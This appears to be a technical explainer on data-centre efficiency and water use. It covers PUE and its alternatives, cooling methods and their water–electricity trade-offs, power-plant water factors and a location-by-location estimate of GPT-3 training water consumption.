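Switching off idle servers also tends to raise the PUE. In the model with 1.5 MW of fixed overhead, cutting the server load from 10 MW to 8 MW lowers the site's total from 14 MW to 11.5 MW but raises the PUE from 1.40 to 1.44.

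For a single job, these errors disappear if the server electricity and the PUE come from the same site and the same arrangement of equipment. Multiplying the liquid-cooled site's 90 units of server electricity by its PUE of 1.31 gives the correct total of 118. Applying that PUE to the 100 units measured on an air-cooled server would give 131, which is 11% too high. This mismatch is a risk in estimates of AI training, which often combine one company's server measurements with another company's PUE.

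### Alternatives to PUE

Engineers working on supercomputers proposed total-power usage effectiveness (TUE) to deal with the fan problem. TUE is facility electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing components, such as processors and memory. It equals PUE multiplied by a second ratio, IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE), which applies the idea of PUE inside the server:

ITUE = server electricity ÷ electricity used by the computing components

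TUE = PUE × ITUE

In the fan example, the components use 90 units in both cases (ignoring losses in the servers' own power supplies). TUE falls from 1.44 to 1.31, correctly showing an improvement. However, TUE is difficult to measure. A data centre operator can meter a cabinet fairly easily, but measuring fans and power supplies separately from processors requires sensors inside every type of server. A colocation operator may not have access to its customers' servers at all. Like PUE, TUE also doesn't show whether chips are idle or inefficient.

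A measure of useful work per kWh would cover those, but nobody has found a definition of useful work that suits every data centre. Floating-point operations are a reasonable unit for AI training but a poor one for storing files or serving web pages. Even computing capacity is hard to measure. The EU scheme asks operators to report their servers' computing capacity, but Heatubun and colleagues suspect that the indicator is too vague and doesn't capture the performance of servers with GPUs.

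Power compute effectiveness, another proposed metric, is the share of a site's electrical capacity that the operator has set aside for computing. It helps with planning when grid connections are scarce, but not with estimating a job's impact, because it measures capacity rather than consumption.

For one training run, the most informative figure is the facility electricity the run used. PUE can be used to estimate this figure when electricity is measured only at the servers.

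### The "efficiency paradox"

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) argue in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* that PUE and WUE hide the growing impact of data centres and encourage operators to build larger ones. They call this the "efficiency paradox".

Onitiu and colleagues argue that techniques such as batching, in which a chip processes several requests together, save less and less energy as operators push them further, and that cheaper AI may attract more use. Saving server electricity doesn't improve the PUE anyway, since server electricity is the denominator. To keep its PUE low while its AI work grows, an operator therefore has to keep upgrading its cooling. In practice, they argue, this means refitting sites to hold more and denser equipment. The PUE stays low while total demand for electricity and water rises, at the expense of people living nearby.

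An improving average PUE can hide growth in a company's total electricity use. For example, if a company's old sites use 100 GWh of server electricity at a PUE of 1.5 and it opens new sites that use 300 GWh at 1.15, the new sites lower its average PUE from 1.50 to 1.24 but raise its facility electricity from 150 GWh to 495 GWh. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, in the same year that its fleet averaged a PUE of 1.09.

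The evidence that the metrics cause the growth is much weaker. Onitiu and colleagues make their case with a hypothetical data centre and a diagram with no dates on its time axis, and they acknowledge that no open data shows data centres becoming inefficient overall. They don't identify an operator that built a larger site to improve its PUE. Companies have a far stronger reason to build, since they expect to sell the computing. Newer equipment and economies of scale would explain the lower PUEs of large sites just as well as the theory does.

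Adding servers to a partly empty site usually lowers its PUE, because the fixed overhead is spread over more computing. Onitiu and colleagues suggest that a site's scores could get worse if its AI work grew without new investment in cooling, but this often doesn't hold for PUE. At a partly empty site, the PUE would rise only if the extra heat forced the site to use less efficient cooling, for example by running chillers it had previously kept in reserve.

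Cheaper computing may well increase demand, but further improvements in PUE can contribute little to that. Lowering a PUE of 1.1 to the minimum of 1.0 would cut electricity use per unit of server load by only 9%. Better chips and software can cut the cost of a computation by far more, so they are more likely to be the cause if efficiency is driving growth.

PUE is a ratio and was never meant to measure totals, so the paradox is not a flaw in the measure, just as it is not a flaw that a car's fuel economy doesn't show how far its owner drives. Donnellan and colleagues consider PUE best suited to tracking one site over time or the general direction of a large group of sites. Total electricity use needs its own figure, which EU operators already report to the same database as their PUE.

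That reply answers the complaint about the metric, but not the one about how governments and companies use it. If a regulator sets only a maximum PUE, a very large site can pass easily while putting heavy pressure on the local grid. Onitiu and colleagues have good reason to ask for more context. They want operators to explain the trade-offs between electricity and water, and performance standards to take water stress into account. They also want regular checks on whether efficiency gains are levelling off, with outsiders given access to the data. This last proposal would probably help most, provided outsiders could see each site's total electricity and water use next to its ratios.

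## Cooling systems and the water used on site

A data centre can remove heat by running fans and refrigeration, which use electricity, or by evaporating water. Many large sites do both. Evaporating more water usually reduces the need for refrigeration, so an operator can often lower its PUE by accepting a higher WUE. *A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres* (2026) collects 83 published WUE figures, which range from almost zero at sites with dry cooling to about 2.5 litres per kWh of server electricity at sites that rely on evaporation.

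### From the chip to the outdoors

Heat leaves a data centre in two stages. Server cooling carries it from the chips into air or liquid that circulates inside the building, and heat rejection then passes it to the outside air. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the strain that data centres put on public water supplies, notes that server cooling consumes no water directly. The water used on site evaporates during heat rejection, apart from some that operators use to keep the air humid.

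"Liquid cooling" describes only how the servers are cooled. In air cooling, fans blow air across the chips. In liquid cooling, pumps can push coolant through cold plates, flat metal containers on top of the chips, or the whole server can sit in a tank of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, which is called immersion cooling. AI servers increasingly need liquid cooling because each cabinet uses so much power, and water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. The coolant usually circulates in a closed loop that the operator fills once. The loop doesn't evaporate water, but the heat still has to leave the building, and may leave through a cooling tower that evaporates water all year.

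An AI data centre under construction in Indiana will use both closed-loop liquid cooling and evaporative cooling. Its developer says the closed-loop system will use no water for most of the year, but Han and colleagues found that the developer has secured up to 30 million litres a day from the local utility for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* describes a hall of air-cooled servers that still depends on cooling towers.

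Liquid cooling makes it easier to cool a data centre without evaporating water. Han and colleagues give typical loop temperatures of 29°C for air-cooled servers and around 40°C for liquid-cooled ones. On a 33°C day, the 40°C loop can release its heat directly to the outside air, but the 29°C loop can't, because heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones. However, air removes about 20% or more of the heat even in liquid-cooled AI racks, and that part needs the cooler loop.

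### How much water evaporates

Evaporating a litre of water at around 30°C absorbs about 2.43 megajoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so:

Water evaporated = 3.6 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 1.5 litres per kWh of heat

If all the heat from the reference job's 1 GWh of server electricity were removed by evaporating water, about 1.5 million litres would evaporate. A site with chillers has more heat to remove, because the electricity they use also becomes heat. A chiller that moves five units of heat per unit of electricity adds 0.2 kWh of heat for every kWh from the servers, which raises the total to about 1.8 million litres. Less water evaporates in cold weather, because the air passing through a cooling tower carries off some of the heat by warming up.

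One colocation company reports an average close to this, 1.55 litres per kWh, for its evaporatively cooled sites, according to Han and colleagues. Dividing a WUE by 1.5 therefore roughly gives the share of heat that leaves by evaporation. That share is about a third for the hypothetical site in the first section, which has a WUE of 0.5. *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, by Microsoft executives Priest and Solomon (2026), gives a company average of 0.27 for 2025, which implies less than a fifth.

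The same arithmetic helps to identify doubtful figures. Han and colleagues mention data centres in Arizona with monthly figures above 9 litres of water per kWh. Evaporating that much water would remove about 6 kWh of heat for every kWh the servers used, so evaporation can't be the whole explanation. Heavy discharge, other water uses on the site or metering errors probably contributed.

Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, quote an estimate of 1.8 litres of water per kWh for AI data centres, five times the modelled US average of 0.36 for 2023. They attribute the gap to the denser heat of AI servers, but the estimate more likely reflects an assumption about which cooling systems AI sites use. Denser servers produce more heat per cabinet, but a kWh produces the same heat in any server. A site that removed all of that heat by evaporating water would use roughly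 1.8 litres per kWh.

### Discharge, withdrawal and consumption

Water leaves its minerals behind when it evaporates. In a cooling tower, the remaining water becomes steadily saltier until scale starts to form on the pipes, so operators drain some of it and replace it with fresh water. Engineers call the drained water blowdown, and most of it goes to municipal sewage works. How much a tower discharges depends on its cycles of concentration, or how many times saltier the operator lets the water become before draining it:

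Discharge = evaporation ÷ (cycles − 1)

For a tower that evaporates 1.5 litres per kWh, ignoring the few droplets that the wind carries away:

| Cycles of concentration | Discharge (L/kWh) | Withdrawal (L/kWh) | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 90% |

Operators can run more cycles by treating the water with chemicals. Going from two cycles to ten cuts withdrawal by 44%, while consumption stays at 1.5 litres. The share of withdrawn water that is consumed rises from 50% to 90% because withdrawal falls, so the higher share does not mean the site is performing worse.

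Cooley and Shimabuku gathered figures for 65 large data centres, of which 36 reported both withdrawal and discharge. The median site consumed 74% of the water it withdrew, equivalent to about four cycles, and individual sites ranged from 10% to 94%. The lowest values probably come from sites that evaporate little water, such as those that pass it through once and return it. Homes consume only 5% to 15% of the water they withdraw, according to Han and colleagues, and send the rest to sewers, so a utility can treat it and return it to a river. A data centre and a housing estate that withdraw the same volume therefore have very different effects on the supply downstream.

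### Ways to reject the heat

Most data centres use one of four methods, or a combination of them.

| Method | Water on site | Electricity | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | High, all year | Low to moderate | Most climates; largest benefit in dry heat |
| Outside air with evaporative assistance | Low, mostly on hot days | Lowest | Cool or mild, or hot and dry |
| Air-cooled chillers | None | Highest | Almost any |
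| Dry coolers | None | Low in cool weather, rising with heat | Cool, or warmer if the loop runs hot |

**Cooling towers.** A chiller usually cools the building loop and passes the heat to a separate water circuit, which runs through the tower. Fans draw air past the falling water. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest returns cooler. On mild days the tower can cool the building loop with the chiller off.

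A cooling tower evaporates water, so it can cool below the ordinary air temperature, which is the limit for equipment that relies on air alone. The tower's limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach when water evaporates into it. On a 40°C day with 15% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 20°C. On a 32°C day with 80% humidity it is about 29°C, so evaporation helps much less in a humid climate.

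**Outside air with evaporative assistance.** The operator blows filtered outdoor air through the server rooms and, in hot weather, cools that air first by evaporating water into it. Microsoft adopted this as its main design in 2008. Priest and Solomon say it uses up to 90% less water than traditional water-based systems because it uses water only when the outdoor temperature exceeds 29.4°C. That happens less than 5% of the time in Dublin and Amsterdam, around 10% in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix. The method also uses little electricity because it has no chillers to run. However, it cools air, so it doesn't by itself serve racks that need liquid cooling.

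**Air-cooled chillers.** A refrigeration unit cools the loop and releases the heat through coils and fans. This works in almost any weather because the compressor can heat the refrigerant well above the outside air temperature. The compressor has to work harder on hotter days.

**Dry coolers** work like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes of warm liquid. They have no compressor, so they can cool the liquid only to within a few degrees of the outside air. Mokkapati and Das (2026), in *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?*, modelled a 10-megawatt site that needs its liquid cooled to 41.7°C, a temperature that suits high-density AI racks. In Phoenix and Las Vegas, dry coolers could not cool the liquid to that temperature in any of the three hot-weather conditions tested. Operators there have to add chillers, evaporate some water or buy servers that tolerate hotter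 liquid.

Hybrid systems use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water in hot weather. Some spray mist into the air before it reaches a dry cooler, a method called adiabatic cooling. Others connect a dry cooler to an existing tower. In a 24-month trial by a US national laboratory, a hybrid of the second type cut WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kWh without using more energy, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026).

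### How PUE and WUE move together

The most systematic comparison is *The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads* (Lei, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and three universities. It simulated eight cooling types in nineteen climate zones, from extremely hot and humid to arctic. Two are basic air-cooled systems, one using an air-cooled chiller and the other using direct expansion, in which refrigerant cools the server room air directly. Two use water-cooled chillers with towers, and one of these can switch the chiller off on mild days. The other four use outside air, with or without evaporative assistance, and have either an air-cooled or a water-cooled chiller as backup. For each combination, the study also varied how well the operator runs the equipment.

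Choosing a cooling system involves a trade-off between water use and energy efficiency. Sites with air-cooled chillers or direct expansion had lower WUEs than those with water-cooled chillers, but usually higher PUEs. Using outside air reduced both, and adding evaporative assistance to it gave the greatest savings.

Within a single cooling type, PUE and WUE rose and fell together, because hot weather and poor operation increase both electricity and water use. An operator that already has cooling towers can therefore often improve both by running the towers better. Priest and Solomon report that WUE at Microsoft's Phoenix sites improved by 23% in one financial year, which they attribute to better control of temperature and humidity and less overcooling.

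The final journal version, *The water use of data center workloads* (2025), reports that water consumption per kWh of server electricity varies by a factor of more than 1,000. This range includes the water that power plants consume, for which the preprint cites hydropower estimates of 0.67 to 1,194 litres per kWh. Cooling alone can't account for such a wide range, since on-site use rarely exceeds a few litres per kWh. Server efficiency varies by a further factor of about ten, so the water needed for a given amount of computing varies by a factor of more than 10,000.

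Lei and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation comes from each input. In the final version the order, from most to least important, is:

1. Server efficiency
2. The off-site water factor of the grid
3. How heavily the servers are used
4. Cooling type
5. How efficiently the cooling and power equipment runs
6. Climate zone
7. The share of inactive servers
8. How often the operator replaces its servers

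The preprint ranked the off-site water factor first, server use second and server efficiency third. Such rankings depend on the range that researchers allow each input. The top three changed order between the two versions, which suggests that they are close in importance. Cooling type ranked below them in both.

The findings apply only loosely to AI because Lei and colleagues measured computing with a 2008 benchmark for ordinary servers, excluded GPUs and did not model liquid cooling. The climate and cooling results should apply to AI better than the server results, since a cooling tower works the same way whatever chips produce the heat. Liquid cooling would probably improve the results for dry systems, because its warmer coolant reduces the need for chillers.

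### The electricity cost of using no water

Two data centres in Nevada are fairly directly comparable because the same company runs both. Han and colleagues report that the site relying mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the site relying heavily on evaporation. If the evaporative site had a PUE of 1.10, the other site's would be 1.17 to 1.21. The reference job would then use an extra 70,000 to 112,000 kWh at the non-evaporative site, which adds 28 to 45 tonnes of CO2 equivalent at 0.4 kg per kWh.

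Han and colleagues also quote company statements that evaporative cooling uses 25% to 35% less electricity. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* applies the same range to cooling power at the summer peak. That is a much smaller saving, because at a site where cooling takes a fifth of the electricity, a 30% cut in cooling power lowers total power by only 6%. The Nevada figures fit this smaller saving better.

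Good design may eliminate dry cooling's energy penalty. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) examines a sample of operating data centres and concludes that well-designed dry and adiabatic systems can match the PUE of evaporative ones in all but the hottest and coldest climates. Design and day-to-day operation affected PUE more than the type of system did. This is consistent with the Nevada comparison, because a well-run dry site can have a lower PUE than a mediocre site with towers, even though an operator equally good at running both would still usually save some electricity by evaporating water in hot weather.

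Microsoft has gone furthest in announcing a switch away from evaporative cooling. Its *Sustainable by design* (2024) describes a "zero-water" design for AI, in which water circulates in a closed loop between the servers and chillers. The company expects each such data centre to save more than 125 million litres of water a year. It based this estimate on an average of 0.30 litres per kWh, which implies a site using around 417 GWh of server electricity a year, a steady load of about 48 megawatts. Microsoft acknowledges that replacing evaporation with mechanical cooling raises PUE. It expects the warmer loops of liquid-cooled servers to keep the annual increase in energy use "nominal", but gives no number.

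Under the total water formula from the first section, removing evaporation lowers consumption only if:

Increase in PUE × off-site water factor < WUE avoided

If power plants consume the US average of 3.1 litres of water per kWh, the design reduces total water consumption at a site with a WUE of 1.5 unless PUE rises by more than 0.48. For a site at 0.30, the limit is 0.10, about the same as the Nevada difference. At an average Microsoft site, an increase of that size would leave total water consumption roughly unchanged and raise carbon emissions by 6% to 10%. The design would still shift consumption from the data centre's local water supply to the power plants' supplies, which may be worthwhile in a dry place like Phoenix, where Microsoft planned one of its two pilots for 2026.

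*Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) tests a wider range of energy penalties for dry cooling, raising the PUE from 1.2 at an efficient evaporative site to as much as 2.0. It finds dry cooling most attractive up to a PUE of about 1.5, where a job's carbon emissions are already 25% higher than at the evaporative site. At the US average off-site water factor, generating the extra electricity for that PUE uses 0.93 litres of water per kWh of server electricity, so the switch saves water at a site that relied on cooling towers but not at one that already evaporated little.

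Mokkapati and Das compared dry coolers with adiabatic coolers, which mist the air, in twelve cities in the western US. Misting cut the electricity used for heat rejection by a median of 30.5%, but took 30 to 210 litres of water for each kWh saved. On the grids they studied, saving a kWh avoids only about 1.6 to 7.3 litres of water consumption at power plants, so misting increases the total. Mokkapati works for a company that makes coolers, and the model relies on the company's unpublished test data. It also counts any spray that misses its target as consumed. Even so, the gap is several-fold, so misting probably does increase total water consumption.

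### Air, cold plates and immersion

In 2025, Microsoft researchers published a life-cycle study in *Nature* that compares air cooling of servers with cold plates and two kinds of immersion. It does not compare ways of rejecting heat. In single-phase immersion the fluid stays liquid, while in two-phase immersion it boils on the hot components and condenses at the top of the tank. Over more than two years, the researchers added up the energy, emissions and water involved in making, running and disposing of the chips, servers, cooling equipment and buildings.

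Compared with air cooling, the three liquid methods had these effects over the full life cycle:

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 15–21% |
| Energy demand | 15–20% |
| Water consumption | 31–52% |

The water figure includes power plants and manufacturing as well as on-site cooling. If the savings came only from using less electricity, water consumption would fall by about the same proportion as energy demand. It falls by roughly twice that, so the estimate presumably also includes less evaporation at liquid-cooled sites, which is plausible because their cooling loops run warmer. A liquid-cooled site whose cooling towers run all year would not achieve the full saving.

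Cold plates performed about as well as immersion cooling. Microsoft is already installing cold plates but doesn't use immersion. The fluids for two-phase immersion currently contain PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that face regulation in the European Union and the United States.

The study covers ordinary processors, and the team was still working on a follow-up for AI chips. Some suppliers would not provide data, so the researchers estimated part of the manufacturing impact, and Microsoft warns that the results are sensitive to design assumptions. Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85% to 90% with any of the cooling methods, several times the reduction from changing the server cooling.

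### What a reported WUE leaves out

Operators do not have to publish WUE in most places, and many don't. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, released in August 2026 by energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, compares the twenty largest data centre operators. Seven publish no WUE. Of the other thirteen, AWS, which funded the research, had the lowest and Meta the second lowest. The paper states that its authors had full editorial independence, and the values come from the companies' own reports, so the funding is unlikely to have changed them. However, the comparison favours operators that cool with electricity instead of water, because it excludes the water used at power plants.

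Some of the thirteen companies report water withdrawal, some report consumption, and some don't specify. A typical site consumes three-quarters of the water it withdraws, so its withdrawal figure is a third higher than its consumption figure. In 2024, Microsoft gave an average WUE of 0.30 based on consumption, but called it a withdrawal figure in a footnote to the same announcement. If the footnote is right, consumption was probably nearer 0.22. Microsoft's 2030 target uses a different measure, withdrawals per megawatt.

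Han and colleagues tried to put twelve operators' US data centres on a common consumption basis for 2024, without naming the companies. They had to estimate some of the missing values. These five show how little one metric reveals about the other:

| Operator | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale-3 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Hyperscale-1 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Colocation-5 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Colocation-3 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
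| Colocation-4 | 1.46 | 0.29 |

The first two operators, both large technology companies, have almost the same PUE, but their WUEs differ by a factor of eight. Across all twelve operators, the technology companies averaged 0.55 litres per kWh and the colocation companies 0.65. Applied to the whole US industry, these averages give about a third more on-site consumption than the Berkeley Lab model that produced the 0.36 figure. The true US average is therefore quite uncertain, even for a country with relatively good data.

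According to Koomey's comparison, neither The Green Grid's method for calculating WUE nor the ISO/IEC standard separates treated sewage from drinking water, so a litre of either counts equally. Recycled, reused or other non-drinking water makes up 99% of the supply at Microsoft's data centres in Singapore, 79% in San Antonio and 74% in Quincy, Washington. Across the 65 sites that Cooley and Shimabuku studied, 76% of the water was of drinking quality. Using treated sewage reduces demand on the local drinking-water plant, but evaporating it still removes water that might otherwise have gone back to a river.

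Most companies publish one WUE for all their sites. Microsoft's figure of 0.27 covers both sites in northern Europe that need no cooling water and sites in Phoenix, so it is a poor guide to the water used by a training run in either place. An average also doesn't show how much water one town has to supply. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, which Lei and colleagues put at 29% of the city's total.

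### Summer peaks

WUE is an annual figure, but water use is often concentrated in a few hot weeks. Han and colleagues compare peak and average use at several sites. At a Phoenix data centre with cooling towers, WUE in the highest month was 1.46 times the annual average. At an Iowa site that needs evaporative assistance only in hot weather, water withdrawal in the highest month was 4.3 times the four-year average. Cooling methods that save water over the year therefore tend to have higher peaks relative to their average use.

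The water a job uses on site depends on the month in which it runs. The Iowa site had an annual WUE of 0.19 in 2022, but its WUE in the highest month was about three times that. Running the reference job in that month would have used around 570,000 litres on site, compared with 190,000 at the annual average.

Water utilities have to size their pipes and treatment works for the day of highest demand. A planned AI data centre in Wisconsin is expected to use an average of about 87,000 litres a day, roughly what a few hundred people use at home, but a capacity of 2.6 million litres a day was requested for it. It would need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for nearly 23 million litres a day, which the existing system could not supply.

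Operators want this water because it reduces their peak demand for power. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that evaporative assistance lowers the highest hourly PUE of the year by 10% to 30% compared with purely dry cooling. A grid connection has to cover the hottest hour, so a lower peak leaves room for more servers. For 100 megawatts of servers, Han and colleagues calculate that evaporation could free about 30 megawatts of capacity, allowing for the power that operators keep in reserve. They value the necessary water infrastructure at $12.5 million to $62.5 million, and power plants that could supply the same 30 megawatts at $37 million to $71 million.

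Where a utility can't meet peak water demand, the operator has to use dry cooling, which takes more electricity. Many data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, already rely on dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that if they all switched to evaporative cooling, their peak water demand would reach 76 to 190 million litres a day. The local utility had less than 114 million litres a day to spare in 2022. This shortage partly explains the area's low WUEs, and the sites use more electricity in summer as a result.

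## Water used at power plants, and why location matters for each litre

A data centre cooled with electricity instead of water still uses water indirectly, because most of the power plants that supply it evaporate some. The off-site water factor, which is the water consumed per kWh of electricity generated, ranges from almost nothing on a grid supplied mainly by wind to more than 20 litres on one that relies on hydropower from large reservoirs. For most AI work, this factor affects total water consumption more than the data centre's own cooling does.

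### How power plants consume water

Coal and nuclear plants, and most gas plants, boil water to make steam that turns a turbine. Most of the water they consume goes to cooling that steam back into water. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), a report from the US technology think tank ITIF, describes the main cooling methods. A once-through plant pumps in water from a river or lake and returns nearly all of it, warmer than before. A plant with cooling towers reuses the same water and evaporates part of it, so it withdraws far less but generally consumes more. More than 60% of US thermal capacity uses cooling towers. Dry cooling uses fans instead and cuts water consumption by over 90%. The fans use 1% to 1.5% of the plant's output, compared with about 0.5% for a tower, and dry cooling works worst on hot days, when demand for electricity peaks.

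A power plant's efficiency also affects how much cooling water it needs. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, which leaves about 2 kWh of heat to remove for every kWh it supplies. Removing all that heat by evaporation would take about 3 litres of water. A modern gas plant turns more than half of its heat into electricity and releases much of the rest through its chimney, so it needs far less cooling water. Solar farms use a little water to wash the panels, and wind turbines use practically none.

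Castrillo Melguizo, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Wattnet*, compiled average values for a tool that tracks the water and carbon footprints of European electricity:

| Source | Operation (L/kWh) | Full life cycle (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 0 | 0.18 |
| Hydropower without a reservoir | 0 | 0.04 |
| Solar | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gas | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Coal | 1.57 | 2.86 |
| Nuclear | 2.04 | 2.26 |
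| Hydropower with a reservoir | 32.81 | 32.81 |

Off-site water factors normally use the operational values. The life-cycle values also include the water needed to extract fuel and build the plant. Including this water makes little difference for nuclear power but raises the figure for biomass from 1.97 litres to 222, presumably because of the water needed to grow the fuel.

### From power plants to a grid average

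A grid's off-site water factor is the average of these values, weighted by the share of electricity that each source supplies:

Off-site water factor = sum over all sources of (share of supply × litres per kWh)

For a hypothetical grid:

| Source | Share of supply | L/kWh | Contribution (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 40% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Nuclear | 20% | 2.04 | 0.41 |
| Wind | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Coal | 15% | 1.57 | 0.24 |
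| Hydropower with a reservoir | 5% | 32.81 | 1.64 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.47 |

Hydropower reservoirs supply 5% of this grid's electricity but account for two-thirds of its water consumption. Replacing all the coal with wind would lower the grid's water consumption factor by about 10%, while replacing the hydropower with wind would lower it to 0.83.

Grids also trade electricity, so the mix that reaches a data centre can differ from the mix that local plants generate. Germany gets only 0.45% of its own generation from reservoirs, but it imports some electricity from Switzerland, where Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues found an average of 9.3 litres of water per kWh in 2024 and peaks of around 20. These imports raise the water factor for German users above that of German power plants alone. In Croatia, which has many reservoirs, summer imports from Slovenia lower the factor.

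### Who owns the evaporation from a reservoir

A dam spreads a river over a much larger surface, so more water evaporates. Many dams also store water for irrigation, supply towns or control floods, so researchers have to decide how much of the evaporation to attribute to electricity. Siddik, Shehabi and colleagues report in *Spatially and Temporally Detailed Water and Carbon Footprints of U.S. Electricity Generation* that some studies attribute all of it to electricity and others attribute none. Siddik and colleagues attribute all of it to the dam's primary purpose.

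Suppose a reservoir loses a billion litres a year to evaporation and its dam generates 50 GWh. Under Siddik and colleagues' method, each kWh is assigned 20 litres if the dam's primary purpose is hydropower, and none if it is irrigation. They consider this method balanced, and across hundreds of dams it probably is. But on a grid with a few large dams, the result can depend heavily on how an official inventory classifies one of them. Their dataset also includes a version of every factor without reservoir evaporation, so readers can easily check how much this choice affects a result.

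### Why the US average is 3.14 or 4.35

Li and colleagues use an average of 3.14 litres of water per kWh for US electricity. They took the figure from the World Resources Institute's 2020 guidance, which they chose because it covers other countries by the same method. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) gives 4.35, based on the method of Siddik and colleagues, and 4.52 for data centre locations. ITIF prefers a figure of about 1.8, which covers only thermal plants.

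Li and colleagues note the gap between 3.14 and 4.35 litres per kWh but don't explain it. Hydropower is a likely cause, because it makes up so much of the higher figure. Thermal plants generate about 81% of US electricity, so at 1.8 litres per kWh they would contribute about 1.4 litres to the average kWh. Nearly all of the remaining 2.9 litres must come from reservoirs. This rough calculation mixes data from different years, but it suggests that about two-thirds of the US factor depends on how researchers account for dams' water use.

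The choice of boundary also matters, because a data centre draws from a shared network and any statement about which plants supply it relies on a convention. *Water and Carbon Footprints of Electricity Are Sensitive to Geographical Attribution Methods* applied seven common conventions to every city in the contiguous United States and found significant differences between the results, much larger in some places than in others. Siddik and colleagues use balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand within each part of the US grid, and track hourly transfers between them.

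Regional differences are larger than the disagreement over the national average. ITIF's figures range from the equivalent of 0.5 litres per kWh in California, which has a lot of solar power, to 7.9 in the Pacific Northwest, which relies on hydropower.

### GPT-3 at seventeen Microsoft locations

Li and colleagues show how these differences affect the training of GPT-3 by applying each location's PUE, WUE and off-site factor to the same 1,287 megawatt-hours. OpenAI trained the model in Microsoft's data centres, but the location is not public, so every row is hypothetical. Water is in millions of litres.

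| Location | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) | Off-site factor (L/kWh) | On-site water | Off-site water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1.19 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 0.03 | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| Texas | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 2.12 | 2.44 |
| Georgia* | 1.12 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 0.08 | 3.33 | 3.41 |
| Virginia | 1.14 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.18 | 3.50 | 3.68 |
| Wyoming | 1.11 | 0.13 | 2.57 | 0.17 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
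| Denmark* | 1.16 | 0.01 | 3.18 | 0.01 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Iowa | 1.16 | 0.14 | 3.10 | 0.18 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Illinois | 1.35 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.95 | 3.88 | 4.83 |
| Netherlands | 1.14 | 0.06 | 3.45 | 0.08 | 5.05 | 5.13 |
| US average | 1.17 | 0.55 | 3.14 | 0.71 | 4.73 | 5.44 |
| Australia* | 1.12 | 0.01 | 4.26 | 0.02 | 6.14 | 6.15 |
| Indonesia* | 1.32 | 1.90 | 2.27 | 2.45 | 3.86 | 6.30 |
| India* | 1.43 | 0 | 3.45 | 0 | 6.34 | 6.34 |
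| Finland* | 1.12 | 0.01 | 4.54 | 0.01 | 6.55 | 6.56 |
| Mexico* | 1.12 | 0.06 | 5.30 | 0.07 | 7.64 | 7.71 |
| Sweden | 1.16 | 0.09 | 6.02 | 0.12 | 8.99 | 9.10 |
| Arizona | 1.18 | 1.63 | 4.96 | 2.10 | 7.53 | 9.63 |
| Washington | 1.15 | 0.95 | 9.50 | 1.22 | 14.06 | 15.29 |

*Under construction in July 2023; Microsoft projected the PUE and WUE.

Power plants account for most of the water consumed at every location, including 61% in Indonesia, which has the highest WUE. WUE is therefore a poor guide to total water consumption. Sweden's WUE is about an eighth of Illinois's, but training in Sweden would consume nearly twice as much water.

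The Indian data centre would use no water on site, yet its total is 6.3 million litres, more than the US average. The Netherlands has the same off-site factor to three decimal places and uses some water on site, but its total is lower because its PUE is 1.14, compared with 1.43 for India. Identical factors are odd for such different grids and may mean that at least one is a default value.

Washington ranks last because of its hydropower, so its position depends on how the calculation treats reservoir evaporation. If excluding that evaporation brought the off-site factor below about 0.7, Washington's total would be lower than Ireland's. National averages can be just as misleading. Northernmost Sweden generates 68% of its electricity from reservoirs. Applying the *Wattnet* value of 32.81 to that share gives a factor of about 22. With Microsoft's Swedish PUE and WUE, training GPT-3 there would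 consume about 34 million litres, more than twice the Washington figure.

Li and colleagues treat the 1,287 megawatt-hours as electricity used by the servers alone. If that figure already includes the building's overhead, every total is too high, by about 10% for an overhead of 10%. The ratios between locations would not change.

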